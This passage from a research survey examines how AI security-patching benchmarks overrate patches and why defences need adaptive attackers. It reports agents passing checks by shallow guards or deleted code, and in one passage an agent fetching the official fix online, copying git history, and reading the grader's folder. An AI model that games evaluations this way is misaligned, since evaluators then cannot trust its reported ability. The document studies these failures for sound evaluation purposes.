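Grading only on the original PoC raises some agents' scores proportionally more than others', so it can change their ranking. OpenHands with GPT-5 beats Atlantis on the original PoC, 96.2% to 92.0%, but solves fewer tasks, 42.3% to 48.4%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Atlantis could spend up to $20 per task and the others only $5. But OpenHands with GPT-5 never used up its $5, so the lower cap probably didn't limit its score.

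The same thing happens between two agents with equal budgets. When both use the OpenHands framework, GPT-5 leads Gemini 3.5 Flash by 18 points on the PoC but trails it by about two points on tasks solved. Two points is only four tasks out of 213, so Gemini may not be the better patcher, but GPT-5's large lead on the PoC doesn't carry over to tasks solved.

RoboDuck passes the semantic checks more often than it stops the original crash. A program without a working patch still behaves normally on many benign inputs, so an agent can get credit on these checks for a patch that fixes nothing. The semantic score is therefore evidence of defensive success only when combined with the security score.

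Most of the semantic failures came from changed behaviour. On average, 95.7% of patches caused no new memory errors on benign inputs, but only 75.5% produced the correct outputs and 79.9% passed the unit tests. Few other benchmarks compare outputs, and without that check the average solve rate would have been 8.1 points higher. Outputs can differ for harmless reasons, so the team read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that none had fixed the flaw.

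Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed a stricter check. In 41 of these, it placed a guard near the crash, as in mruby, and other inputs could still reach the flaw by a different route. Other patches blocked the attack by damaging the program. In nDPI, a library that identifies types of network traffic, Buttercup removed an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

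Even the strict grades are slightly too high. The team read patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of Atlantis's still left the cause partly unfixed. This lowers Codex's share of tasks with a correct patch from 59% to about 55%.

### Experts read the patches from the AI Cyber Challenge

Another experiment relied more on reading the patches. After the AI Cyber Challenge ended, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran two patching agents on its 63 flaws for *SoK*, their study of the competition. The organisers had written most of these flaws by hand so that models couldn't have seen the fixes in training. The agents were Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Team Atlanta, whose system Atlantis had won the competition. Both worked in ideal laboratory conditions, with a PoC, a crash report and several attempts for each flaw.

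A patch passed the automatic checks if the program compiled, the PoC no longer worked and the project's functional tests succeeded. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 were wrong (38%), as were 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). So the automatic checks were unreliable even when they included the projects' own tests as well as the PoC.

Many of the errors resemble the one in mruby. When a program got stuck in an infinite loop, the agents often capped the number of iterations instead of fixing the faulty condition. Other errors would have been hard to spot without knowing the program. A patch to libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but produced wrong colours along the edges of images, because converting a pixel's colour also depends on the neighbouring pixels. A patch to a Java library for archive files was supposed to stop an archive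 from writing outside its own folder, but it also rewrote the links inside archives when it should only have checked them.

The labor involved may explain why assessors seldom check patches by hand. In the experiment, Claude Code's work on the flaws cost about $120 in model fees, and the manual checking took a person-week.

The more accurate teams in the competition submitted a smaller share of wrong patches than these two agents. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches were wrong, as were 21% of those from Trail of Bits, the company that built Buttercup. One team, Shellphish, had no wrong patches, but Zhang and colleagues think this probably reflects a strict filter and the particular flaws it patched. Before submitting a patch, the accurate teams generally tried several PoCs on it, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model criticise the patch. Strict checks therefore seem to help the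 systems that write patches as well as the people who grade them.

MultiRetrieval ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and Claude Code ran on the closest release still available. Team Atlanta has since reported that general coding agents with newer models patch the same flaws well. But in *PatchBench*, 39% of the Codex patches that stopped the original crash failed a stricter check, though the Maryland team had deliberately picked flaws that invite this kind of mistake.

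### Why other regradings found larger or smaller gaps

Four other teams used different checks to regrade patches written mostly by older models. Meta asked security experts to help review 44 patches by its model Llama 4 Maverick that had stopped a crash and then survived ten minutes of fuzzing. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and three agents on 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python programs, checking the patches first with a PoC and then with unit tests as well. *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered 100 flaws in Python projects, ran the projects' functional tests on patches that defeated the exploit, and then manually reviewed the ones that passed. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, 2026) ran three repair systems on 101 memory flaws and manually reviewed every patch that stopped the PoC.

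| Study | Patches that passed the simple check | Stricter check | Patches that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 44 | Reading | 5 (11%) |
| Zheng and colleagues | 132 | Reading | 74 (56%) |
| Bui and colleagues | 119 | Functional tests, then reading | 98 (82%) |
| Wei and colleagues | 638 | Unit tests | 557 (87%) |

The survival rate ranges from 11% to 87%, so no single correction factor works for every patching score. Much of the spread comes from differences in how the teams set up their experiments.

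Meta's basic patch generator could rewrite only one function, which had to be on the stack trace, so no model could have fixed a flaw whose cause lay elsewhere. Across the 113 flaws in that test, the models stopped the crash about 60% of the time, but only 5% to 11% of the flaws got a patch that also passed fuzzing and a comparison of memory with the human repair. These figures come from the models of early 2025 and are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

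The 44 patches are more useful as a test of the checker. The memory comparison accepted 12 of them, and human readers rejected 7 of those 12, so it was wrong about most of the patches it accepted even though it had the human repair to compare with. It did accept all five patches that the readers considered right, but five are too few to show that it rarely rejects good patches. A checker that rejects 45% of good patches would still accept all five about one time in twenty. *PatchBench* compares only the program's final outputs, because a good patch can reach the same result with different values in memory.

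In each of the two studies at the bottom of the table, further tests removed about one patch in eight. Functional tests removed 15 of the 119 patches in the study by Bui and colleagues, and unit tests removed 81 of the 638 in the study by Wei and colleagues. The ranking changed in the Wei study too, where DeepSeek-V3 fell from third of 13 systems on the PoC alone to joint seventh once the unit tests counted. Nobody then read the remaining 557 patches, so at most 87% of the 638 were correct.

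Bui and colleagues did read their patches, and judged only 6 of the 104 wrong. This is a much better result than in the AI Cyber Challenge, although the automatic checks sound similar. One likely reason is that the exploit checks came from tests that maintainers had added along with their fixes. Such a test checks whether the program does what it should with a malicious input, such as rejecting it. This gives much more information than a PoC that merely crashes the program. The agents were also given the lines that the human fix had changed, so they could hardly patch the wrong part of the program, which was the most common failure in *PatchBench*.

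A project's tests can also miss a serious error. *DeepDiff* describes a candidate patch for OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, with one condition inverted, so that the patched program rejects every valid name. The program compiles, passes the developers' tests and no longer crashes on the PoC, because it rejects the PoC too. Across a larger collection of patches that changed a program's behaviour, comparing each patched program with the original raised the share that testing caught from 6% to 64%.

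Functional tests are even weaker evidence of security when nobody runs an exploit. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 runs by seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed its functional checks but was insecure. In almost half of these, the agent had left out a protection that the task required. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and some tasks involved writing new code rather than repairing existing code.

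Zheng and colleagues raise the separate question of what a patch is for. Their system, CodeMechanic, inserts a check just before the dangerous memory access and shuts the program down if the check fails. It doesn't try to repair the flaw, but it gives the developers time to write a proper fix. With such a patch, anyone could knock the warehouse server from the first section offline with a long name, but nobody could become an administrator that way, and many owners would accept that for a week.

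The researchers counted such stopgaps as acceptable, and by this standard 74 of the 132 patches (56%) passed. Only 26 (20%) did the same job as the developers' repair. The ranking of the other two systems also depends on the standard. San2Patch stopped the crash more often than PatchAgent, 45 times to 36, but had fewer acceptable patches, 17 to 23. The researchers were grading their own system against its rivals, so an independent assessment would be useful.

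### How often people get security fixes wrong

People write bad fixes too, so a failure rate of 40% should be compared with theirs. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Frank Li and Vern Paxson estimated that about 7% of security fixes in open-source projects failed to remove the flaw completely and about 5% caused new problems. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Zuoning Yin and colleagues studied fixes for bugs of all kinds in four large operating systems and reported that at least 15% to 24% of the fixes in their samples were wrong.

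These human figures are similar to the 16% and 21% from the best teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, but the two sets are not directly comparable. The human figures rest largely on mistakes that somebody later noticed and corrected, so the true rates are probably higher. However, the human fixes had already been through whatever review their projects required, while most of the AI patches came straight from the agent. A fairer comparison would use human developers' first drafts, or AI patches that a maintainer had reviewed.

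The regrading experiments can't measure how often human developers' fixes are correct, because they mostly use those fixes as the standard for judging AI patches. Bui and colleagues counted a patch as correct only if it was equivalent to the developers' own, which gives the developers a perfect score by definition.

Studies that closely checked the human-written reference patches found problems in them. A widely used dataset lists a change to Skia, a graphics library, as the fix for a buffer overflow. *PatchBench* found that the change only altered how the fuzzer's input was read, so the PoC no longer triggered the crash but the overflow remained. The mistake may be the dataset's, since Skia's developers may never have meant the change as a fix. Wei and colleagues had eight senior experts review 1,000 human patches that other researchers had already trimmed to the essential lines, and the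 experts revised 103 of them. Some of those fixes were unsuitable, but others had been trimmed incorrectly, so the 10% revision rate isn't the developers' error rate.

The evidence supports the claim that simple checks overrate AI patches, but it doesn't show how much worse those patches are than human ones. An experiment could measure the difference by having the same experts grade human and AI patches for the same flaws without knowing who wrote which, but none of these teams ran one.

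### What regrading leaves unmeasured

Most of these teams read only the patches that had passed, so they learned much more about how many bad patches a check accepts than about how many good ones it rejects. Bui and colleagues concede that some of the 15 patches their functional tests rejected may have been correct and failed only because a test was fragile. Expert readers aren't a perfect standard either, since the two in that study scored 0.67 for agreement before they discussed their differences, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means full agreement.

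The strictest checks, such as the output comparison in *PatchBench*, also need a reference patch, which a defender with a new flaw doesn't have. A maintainer could instead compare the patched program with the old one, as *DeepDiff* does, but a good fix sometimes changes what the program does with harmless input. For example, the developers of OpenSC once fixed a flaw in a way that deliberately made the program stop and report an error where it used to carry on. The comparison flags this intended change too, so a person still has to decide whether a flagged change is acceptable.

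A patch can be wrong without being dangerous. The libavif patch with the odd colours would annoy users without helping an attacker. Even a remaining crash, like the one from the 5,000-letter name, may be hard to turn into a working attack, and none of these teams tried. A patch that passes the stricter checks may also still be unsafe. The fuzzers in *PatchBench* ran on the flawed program, not on the agents' patched versions, so their attacks weren't adapted to each patch. Nobody read an individual patch and looked for a way around it.

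## How the design of a patching test moves its score

OpenAI's agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, gets very different scores across patching benchmarks. *PatchBench* reports that Codex passes 97% of the tasks in SEC-bench, whose test only replays the PoC, but 59% of those in *PatchBench*. Codex scores 84% on a third benchmark, PatchEval-Verified. The benchmarks contain different flaws, some harder than others, so these scores don't show how much of the spread comes from the way patches are marked. To find out, a researcher would have to keep the flaws fixed and change only the test.

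Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, did this with 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. Of these bugs, 62 are in programs written in Go, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++. Each patch goes through four checks:

1. The patched program must build.
2. It must survive ten runs of the PoC, because some flaws cause a crash only some of the time.
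3. It must pass the project's existing tests.
4. It must pass the developer's test, which the maintainers added together with their own fix.

### A patch that breaks PHP's range() function

A bug in the programming language PHP shows what the developer's test adds. PHP's range() function takes two values and lists everything from one to the other, so range(1, 4) gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and range('a', 'd') gives a, b, c, d. The function has to determine whether its arguments are numbers or text.

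PHP has a numeric code for each type of value: 5 for a decimal number, 6 for text and 7 for an array. Inside range(), a single digit in quotation marks, such as '0', also gets a 7, because it could be a character or a number. If either argument's code is 6 or more, the function adds the two codes. If the sum is below 12, it treats one argument as a number and builds a list of numbers. Otherwise it treats both arguments as text.

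The arguments in range(9.9, '0') have the codes 5 and 7, which add up to 12. The function wrongly treats 9.9 as text, reads memory that it shouldn't, and crashes. The PoC that Le and colleagues describe, range(9.9, []), replaces '0' with an empty array and gives the same sum.

The maintainers replaced the addition with a direct check of whether either code is below 6. If so, the function builds a list of numbers. An AI repair tool instead added a check, just before the function reads the text, that stops with an error unless both arguments are text. Neither version crashes, and both pass PHP's existing tests.

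But PHP's documentation allows range() to take a mixture of numbers and text. The call range(9.9, '0') should return a list of ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9, and the AI tool's version returns an error. The patch therefore fails the developer's test, which makes this call and compares the result with those ten numbers. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reprints the test.

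### How three Claude models did

Le and colleagues gave the 112 bugs to three of Anthropic's models, using the same open-source agent software each time.

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7, the newest of the three models, stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the developer's test. The three models score about the same on the existing tests, which is unsurprising because the unpatched program would usually pass them too.

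Newer models seem to have improved on the developer's test by more than the marginal amount the study describes. Between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, the share of patches passing that test rose by 17 points, while the share stopping the crash rose by less than 13. Among the patches that stopped the crash, failures on the developer's test fell from 44% to 33%. A test that only replays the PoC therefore overstates how well these models patch and understates how much they have improved.

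### What the assessor tells the agent

In another experiment, Le and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.0 on all the bugs twice, once with the commands for building and testing each project and once without. With the commands, the share of C and C++ patches that stopped the crash rose from 72% to 92%. In Go and Rust, it changed by four points or less. An agent has to build a program to check its patch. Nearly all Go and Rust projects use their language's standard commands, so an agent can guess them, whereas the commands for C and C++ projects vary from project to project.

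The 20 points amount to five bugs out of 25, and each condition ran only once. Even if the commands led to five more successful patches and ruined none, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided one time in 16, as often as five coin tosses all land the same way. On the developer's test, the gain was only two bugs. The effect makes sense, but this experiment doesn't establish how large it is.

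Showing the agent the PoC had a clearer effect in Go, where the PoC is a short program that calls the faulty code. It raised the number of patches that stopped the crash from 43 to 59 out of 62, but the number that passed the developer's test rose only from 26 to 30. The agent probably gained so much more on the crash check because it had seen the exact check that would grade it. In C and C++, where most of the PoCs are files of raw data, showing them changed neither score. Those agents already had a crash report that showed where the program failed.

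### Answers within the agent's reach

Most patching benchmarks use old flaws with public fixes, so an agent may be able to look up the answer. Le and colleagues documented three ways this happened with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5.

One bug was in xz, a compression package for Go. After reading the bug report, the agent made four web requests, the last of which fetched the maintainers' fix. The agent's patch then passed both the PoC and the developer's test.

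For a bug in bluemonday, which strips dangerous code out of web pages, the researchers deliberately left in place the project's git history, a record of every change to its code. The bug report mentioned an earlier, related issue, so the agent searched the history for it, found a change that contained the fix it needed, and copied that change almost line for line. A human developer would probably have searched the history too, so it is hard to call this cheating, but the result provides little evidence of how the agent would handle a flaw that nobody has fixed.

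The researchers caused another leak themselves. In an early version of their set-up, the agent could read the grader's folder, which included a configuration file giving the location of the official patch. The agent's edits to PHP matched that patch exactly. Permission errors of this kind affected about 5% of cases when the team ran the whole dataset.

Such leaks could be common. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found that six supply the complete git history, including the fix. None of the 13 cuts off network access completely. Switching off the agent's search tool isn't enough, because an agent with a command line can download the fix directly.

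Taking away the command line can distort the score in the other direction. Gatti Pinheiro (2026), in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, did this to stop agents from looking up answers. Two models from the company Poolside kept calling the missing command line in 22 of their 120 runs, sometimes wasting several of their 20 permitted turns. None of the OpenAI models in the test did so. Removing the command line may therefore have lowered the Poolside models' scores for reasons unrelated to their ability to repair code.

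### Fixes the model may have memorised

A model can also have seen a fix during training, and no restriction on the agent's tools will remove that knowledge. *PatchBench* includes a separate experiment on this, using the 300 tasks in SEC-bench. The team measured how closely each AI patch resembled the developers' own, on a scale from 0 to 1:

similarity = 0.3A + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.2D

A is the overlap between short sequences of words and symbols in the changed lines. B is the same overlap with extra weight on the programming language's keywords. C compares the structure of the surrounding code, such as its loops and conditions, and D compares how values pass from one variable to another. Before measuring the overlap in the changed lines, the team removed comments and substituted placeholders for details such as the wording of error messages. It also kept added and deleted lines separate, since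 adding a check and deleting it are opposite changes.

Three security researchers judged 100 patches by eye, and the team set the threshold for a near-copy at 0.75 to match their majority view. On another 100 patches, the researchers agreed that everything above the threshold was substantially similar to the developers' fix. They also found that 1.1% of the patches below it were substantially similar.

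The team then tested each model in two ways. In one, the model received the code that the developers had changed and wrote a patch without running anything. In the other, it worked as an agent with the whole project, the PoC and the commands for testing its patch.

| Model | Near-copies when working alone | Near-copies when working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
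| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

The average rose from 11% to 25%. The team suggests that agents see more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall the fix. But agents can also test their ideas, which may lead them to work out the same short fix as the developers without recalling it. For example, there are a limited number of ways to write a length check for a buffer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to know how often two human programmers working independently on the same flaw write nearly identical patches.

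*PatchBench* altered the code in its tasks to prevent models from copying patches from memory. On these tasks, the share of near-copies of the reference patch fell to between 0% and 1.4%, as expected if the models had been relying on memory. However, these tasks are also harder, and about 40% of the patches changed entirely different parts of the program from the reference patch, so they couldn't have resembled it anyway.

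The lenient check explains Codex's 97% on SEC-bench much better than memory does. Codex passed 292 of the 300 tasks, and 66 of its patches were near-copies. Even if all 66 passed, so did 226 of the other 234, which is also 97%. Memorised fixes would matter more under a strict check, where patches the model worked out for itself are more likely to fail.

### When tests reject good patches

So far the errors have mostly made AI systems look better than they are. Tests can also fail a patch that is right.

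Gatti Pinheiro's benchmark, CVE-Bench, covers 20 recent flaws in Python projects. A test of exploitation and a larger repair benchmark by Wang, Liu and Xiao are also called *CVE-Bench*. Many of the maintainers' fixes came without tests, so Gatti Pinheiro had Claude Sonnet write tests from the public description of each flaw, the old code and the fix. Each test had to fail on the flawed program and pass on the repaired one.

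On 28 May 2026, Gatti Pinheiro announced that five of the tests had rejected valid fixes. Correcting them raised each model's score by three to seven points, or about two to four of its 60 runs. The models' ranking stayed the same, but some differences between OpenAI's models and Poolside's became statistically significant only after the correction.

Such tests are easy to miss because a test that requires some detail of the maintainers' design will fail before their fix and pass after it, just like a good test. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how researchers judge patches to ordinary software, describes the same problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. A team adding stricter tests to the benchmark found that in 53 tasks the new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, and had to revise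 or remove those tests.

PATCHEVAL, whose 230 vulnerabilities appeared in the previous section, had this fault too. Its maintainers released a revised version, PatchEval-Verified, in July 2026. The benchmark's page, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), explains that some of the old PoC tests came from the vulnerable projects' own test suites and were too closely tied to one way of fixing the vulnerability.

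Comparing a program's internal values, as Meta's AutoPatchBench does, creates a similar risk. Suppose one patch to the warehouse server refuses a long name before copying it, while another copies it into a larger buffer and then refuses it. Both patches keep attackers out and look the same to customers, but they leave different values in memory, so the comparison could reject a good patch.

Sometimes a technical fault in the test set-up lowers the score. In Fiber, a framework for building websites, Claude Code repaired the flaw correctly and then updated an existing test to cover it. The maintainers had rewritten the same test, and their version clashed with Claude Code's edits when the grader tried to insert it. The maintainers' test never ran, and the grader recorded a failure. Such clashes affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run, although Le and colleagues now avoid them by restoring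 the original test files first. They also found that every command was delayed by about two minutes because their set-up hadn't connected the small model that Claude Code uses to check each command for safety. On a slow project, these delays could use up the agent's time.

Other tests are broken. *ExploreRepair* (2026), which describes a system for repairing flaws, left out seven PATCHEVAL cases because their tests wouldn't compile with the flawed program. A test that can't compile fails every patch. *ExploreRepair* also left out five of the 40 flaws in another benchmark, VulnLoc+, because their tests already passed on the unfixed program, which can reward an agent for doing nothing. *ContraFix* (2026), which presents another repair system, attributes some mismatches on PATCHEVAL to outdated expectations in the tests and to changes in the software around them.

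One easy way to find such faults is to check whether AI patches that exactly copy the developers' fix are recorded as passing, as they should be. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) did this for archived test results on ordinary Java bugs. On bugs where GPT-4 and a model called RepairLLaMA had both reproduced the fix, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. A comparison based on those records would be unfair to GPT-4. Most of the other recorded failures seem real, because 147 of the 152 that Nafis successfully re-ran failed again.

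Extra tests can only count against a patch, so running more of them won't necessarily correct a bad comparison. Nafis spent almost 35 hours of computing time on extra tests that could not have settled one comparison between two methods, while re-running the developers' own fix settled it in less than an hour.

### Correctness or conformity

A developer's test records what the maintainers wanted. In the range() example, the documentation confirms that the behavior they wanted is correct, so failing the test is good evidence of an error. Other tests are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues reprint one from Exiv2, a program that reads the information stored in photographs. The test requires Exiv2 to respond to a malformed file with exit code 253 and one exact message. A patch that safely rejects the file but returns a different exit code fails the test. The patch is wrong if other programs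 depend on that code, but otherwise it only departs from the maintainers' choice.

A fair test would require only what a careful programmer could have learned from the documentation, the surrounding code or the bug report before seeing the fix. Nobody seems to have sorted failures on developers' tests by whether the test was fair in this sense. Yu and colleagues came closest, in a study of 209 flaws in C and C++ projects. Three repair systems using models from 2025 produced 2,952 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests, but 1,250 of them (42%) failed the developer's test. Le and colleagues found similar results, but Shi and Xing worked on both studies, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent teams.

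Yu and colleagues attributed 680 of the failures to breaking a specification, 55 to poor coding practice, and the other 515 to misidentifying the root cause. They put a patch in this last group whenever it changed a different function from the one the developers changed. Many of these patches probably are superficial guards like the one in mruby, but programmers can sometimes repair a flaw properly in more than one place, and this criterion doesn't allow for that.

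Such cases are hard to judge in ordinary software too. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 29.6% of patches that had passed SWE-bench's checks behaved differently from the developers' versions. Wu and colleagues report that the researchers then examined 77 of these patches by hand, judged 22 wrong and four right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. If people who have read both versions can't decide about two thirds of the patches, many results from a test that gives every patch a firm pass or fail must be less certain than they appear.

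Developers' tests also pass some bad patches. Yu and colleagues read all 1,702 patches that had passed and found that 172 (10%) avoided the problem instead of solving it, for example by deleting a safety check or reserving far more memory than the program needed.

The pass rate on developers' tests is strictly neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of good patches, since the tests accept some bad patches and probably reject some good ones. These two kinds of error explain why Yu and colleagues treat the rate as an upper limit, while Le and colleagues recommend reading it as a lower limit on real quality. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the errors would cancel out if about 14% of the failing patches were correct. For Opus 4.7, the share of good patches could be somewhat below 61% or well above it, though it is unlikely to exceed the 90% that stopped the crash.

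### Why exploit tests need less judgement

Tests of attack share several of these problems. Someone may have published an exploit for the flaw, the git history may contain a fix that reveals where the flaw is, and a careless set-up may leave the flag in a file the agent can read. The tools and instructions the agent receives also affect its score. But once the assessor has closed the leaks, marking the attempt takes little judgement, because a working attack is proof of success, whatever method the model used.

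PatchEval-Verified makes patches somewhat simpler to score. Its revised tests aim to check whether an attacker could still exploit the flaw, however it was repaired. This avoids penalising unusual patches, but the assessor still needs separate tests of the program's normal behaviour, and somebody has to decide what that behaviour should be.

An exploit test can also reveal that the maintainers' fix was inadequate, which their own test is unlikely to do. According to the project's page, some official fixes may fail the new tests because they may not fully remove the flaw.

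## Experiments in which the attacker responds to the defence

Assessors write exploit tests, even good ones, before they see the patches those tests will grade. Real attackers can get the patched version, study what changed and look for a way round it. Adding dozens of crashing inputs from a fuzzer doesn't solve this problem, because those inputs aren't based on the patch either.

A fixed attacker is a set of attacks that the assessor chooses before knowing the defence and doesn't change afterwards. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs attacks against it. A defence can do very well against a fixed attacker but fail completely against an adaptive one.

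### An average and a worst case

Let s(a, d) be the chance that attack a succeeds against defence d. For a fixed set of n attacks, the usual score is the average:

F(d) = [s(a₁, d) + s(a₂, d) + … + s(aₙ, d)] / n

An adaptive attacker chooses after seeing d, so the score that matters is the highest one within reach:

W(d, b) = max s(a, d), taken over every attack a in A(d, b)

A(d, b) contains the attacks that someone who has studied d could find and carry out with budget b. The budget can cover money, computing time, working hours and the number of tries. If b is large enough for A(d, b) to include the fixed set, W can't be lower than F, because an average never exceeds the maximum. Increasing b can raise W but can't lower it.

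Suppose the owner of the warehouse server installs a filter, and an assessor replays 100 recorded attacks against it. The filter always stops 98 of them and never stops the other two, so F is 2%. An attacker who works out which two get through will send one of those instead of inventing a new attack, so W is 100%.

Now suppose another filter lets each of the 100 attacks through 5% of the time, at random. Its F is 5%, so it looks worse. But an attacker with one try and no better attack has only a 5% chance of getting in. With 50 tries, that chance rises to 92%, as with the unreliable exploit described earlier. Which filter the owner should prefer depends on whether attackers can choose their attack and how many times they can try, and F doesn't account for either.

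Testers can report only the best attack they found, which gives a lower limit on W. A defence that survives an adaptive test may therefore be weaker than it looks.

### Re-tests of published defences

An early example comes from image recognition, where researchers had found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an AI model misclassify an image. Many teams published defences, and in 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine from a leading AI conference. Seven relied on hiding the information that standard attacks use to decide which pixels to change. This hindered those attacks but did much less to make the model hard to fool. Attacks designed for these seven defences defeated six completely and one partly.

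After that, more teams tried adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, although the original papers had attempted adaptive tests. They chose these defences partly for their teaching value, so the result doesn't show how often defences fail in general. It does show that a reported adaptive test gives little assurance that a defence works. A team that attacks its own defence also has a reason to stop early, since a successful attack would undermine its paper.

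The experience may have affected what researchers publish. In Zhang's count of cited papers, attack papers outnumber defence papers by 4.6 to 1 at CVPR and 17 to 1 at ECCV, both computer-vision conferences. Zhang suggests that defences in this field often struggled to gain lasting credibility.

The same pattern has appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

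### Network defenders that meet an unfamiliar attacker

Researchers who build autonomous network defenders mostly test them in simulators. The defenders usually learn by reinforcement learning, playing against a simulated attacker many times and adjusting their behaviour to improve their score. Many teams compare their defenders on the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions.

The network in the second challenge, CAGE 2, has 13 computers. The defender can inspect a computer, remove malicious software from it, restore it to a clean state or set up a decoy. It loses points when the attacker gains access and when it restores a computer, so a perfect score is zero. The attackers follow scripts. B-Line has prior knowledge of the network and goes straight to the critical server, while Meander explores and takes over each part of the network before moving on.

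Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, entered six trained defenders in this competition, one of which came second. They then wrote a new attacker, a version of Meander that sometimes wastes turns on machines it already controls. Three simple, untrained defenders did better against it than against Meander. Five of the six trained defenders did worse, by 11% to 65%, and the sixth improved by 27%. Because the new attacker was weaker against the simple defenders, the drop suggests that the trained ones had learned to counter Meander specifically rather than to defend a network in general. The loss was small in absolute terms, though. The runner-up's score fell from −19 to −27, while the best of the simple defenders scored −175.

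McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, found bigger drops in a reimplementation of CAGE 2:

| Defender trained against | Score against B-Line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-Line | −19 | −104 |
| Meander | −79 | −61 |
| Both | −40 | −79 |

McFadden and colleagues conclude that training against both attackers makes a defender less brittle, but their results only partly support this. Averaged over the two attackers, the defender trained on B-Line alone scores −62 and the one trained on both scores −60, which is well within the margin of error. When each defender is scored by its worse result, the one trained on B-Line alone comes last by a wide margin, but the one trained on Meander alone does as well as the one trained on both. So even with only two attackers, which defender looks good depends on whether they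 are scored by their average or their worst result.

The same team reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security. In 35% of the papers, the researchers failed to account for conditions that change over time, and in another 20% they accounted for them only partly. Most often, they overlooked the behaviour of others, for example by assuming that the attacker never changes.

### Attackers trained against a particular defender

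The attackers in those experiments were new to the defenders but weren't designed to beat a particular one, which turns out to make a large difference. King, Bowman and Huang (2025) reported in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a defender which represents the network as a graph coped well with unfamiliar scripted attackers in CAGE 2. Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, then trained attackers against four defenders for CAGE 4, a later challenge with a team of defenders and a larger network. One of the four was a graph-based defender from King's team.

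| CAGE 4 defender | Scripted attacker | Attacker trained by a standard method | Trident's trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| H-MARL, another version | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| MARL | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |

Trident's attacker increased the defenders' losses by 628% on average, and the graph-based defender's losses roughly tenfold. The attacker used three graphics processors and a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It could learn from records of earlier contests but couldn't look inside the simulator.

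The attacker trained by a standard method had also practised against each defender separately, but it increased losses by only 36% on average. An assessor who tested only this attacker could have truthfully reported that the defenders held up fairly well against an adaptive attacker.

The second-to-last result in the table shows that this attacker was too weak, because it did only a third as much damage to the second version of H-MARL as the script did. W can't be lower than the result of an attack that is already available, so training had failed to find an attack at least as damaging as the script. Using the script's result wherever it is more damaging raises the average from 36% to 53%. In CyberWheel, another simulator, the standard method did slightly better than Trident, reducing the defender's reward from 4,575 to −66, while Trident reduced it to 36. Testers can't know in advance which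 attacker will be strongest, so they should try several.

It is harder to tell how much of the damage comes from adapting to the defender, because some attackers are more destructive whoever is defending. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) altered the scripted attacker by hand, without training it against any defender, so that it took full control of machines faster, returned to the ones it held and spent more time doing damage. H-MARL Expert's score still fell from −136 to −843, almost exactly the score it got against Trident's attacker. The score of KEEP, a graph-based defender in the competition, fell from −187 to −1,116.

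Most of H-MARL Expert's apparent weakness may therefore be a weakness against any aggressive attacker. The comparison is rough, since the two teams ran their simulations differently and Rice's team described its attacker in a format borrowed from Trident. Running each new attacker against some simple defenders as well, as Wolk and colleagues did, would help tell the two explanations apart.

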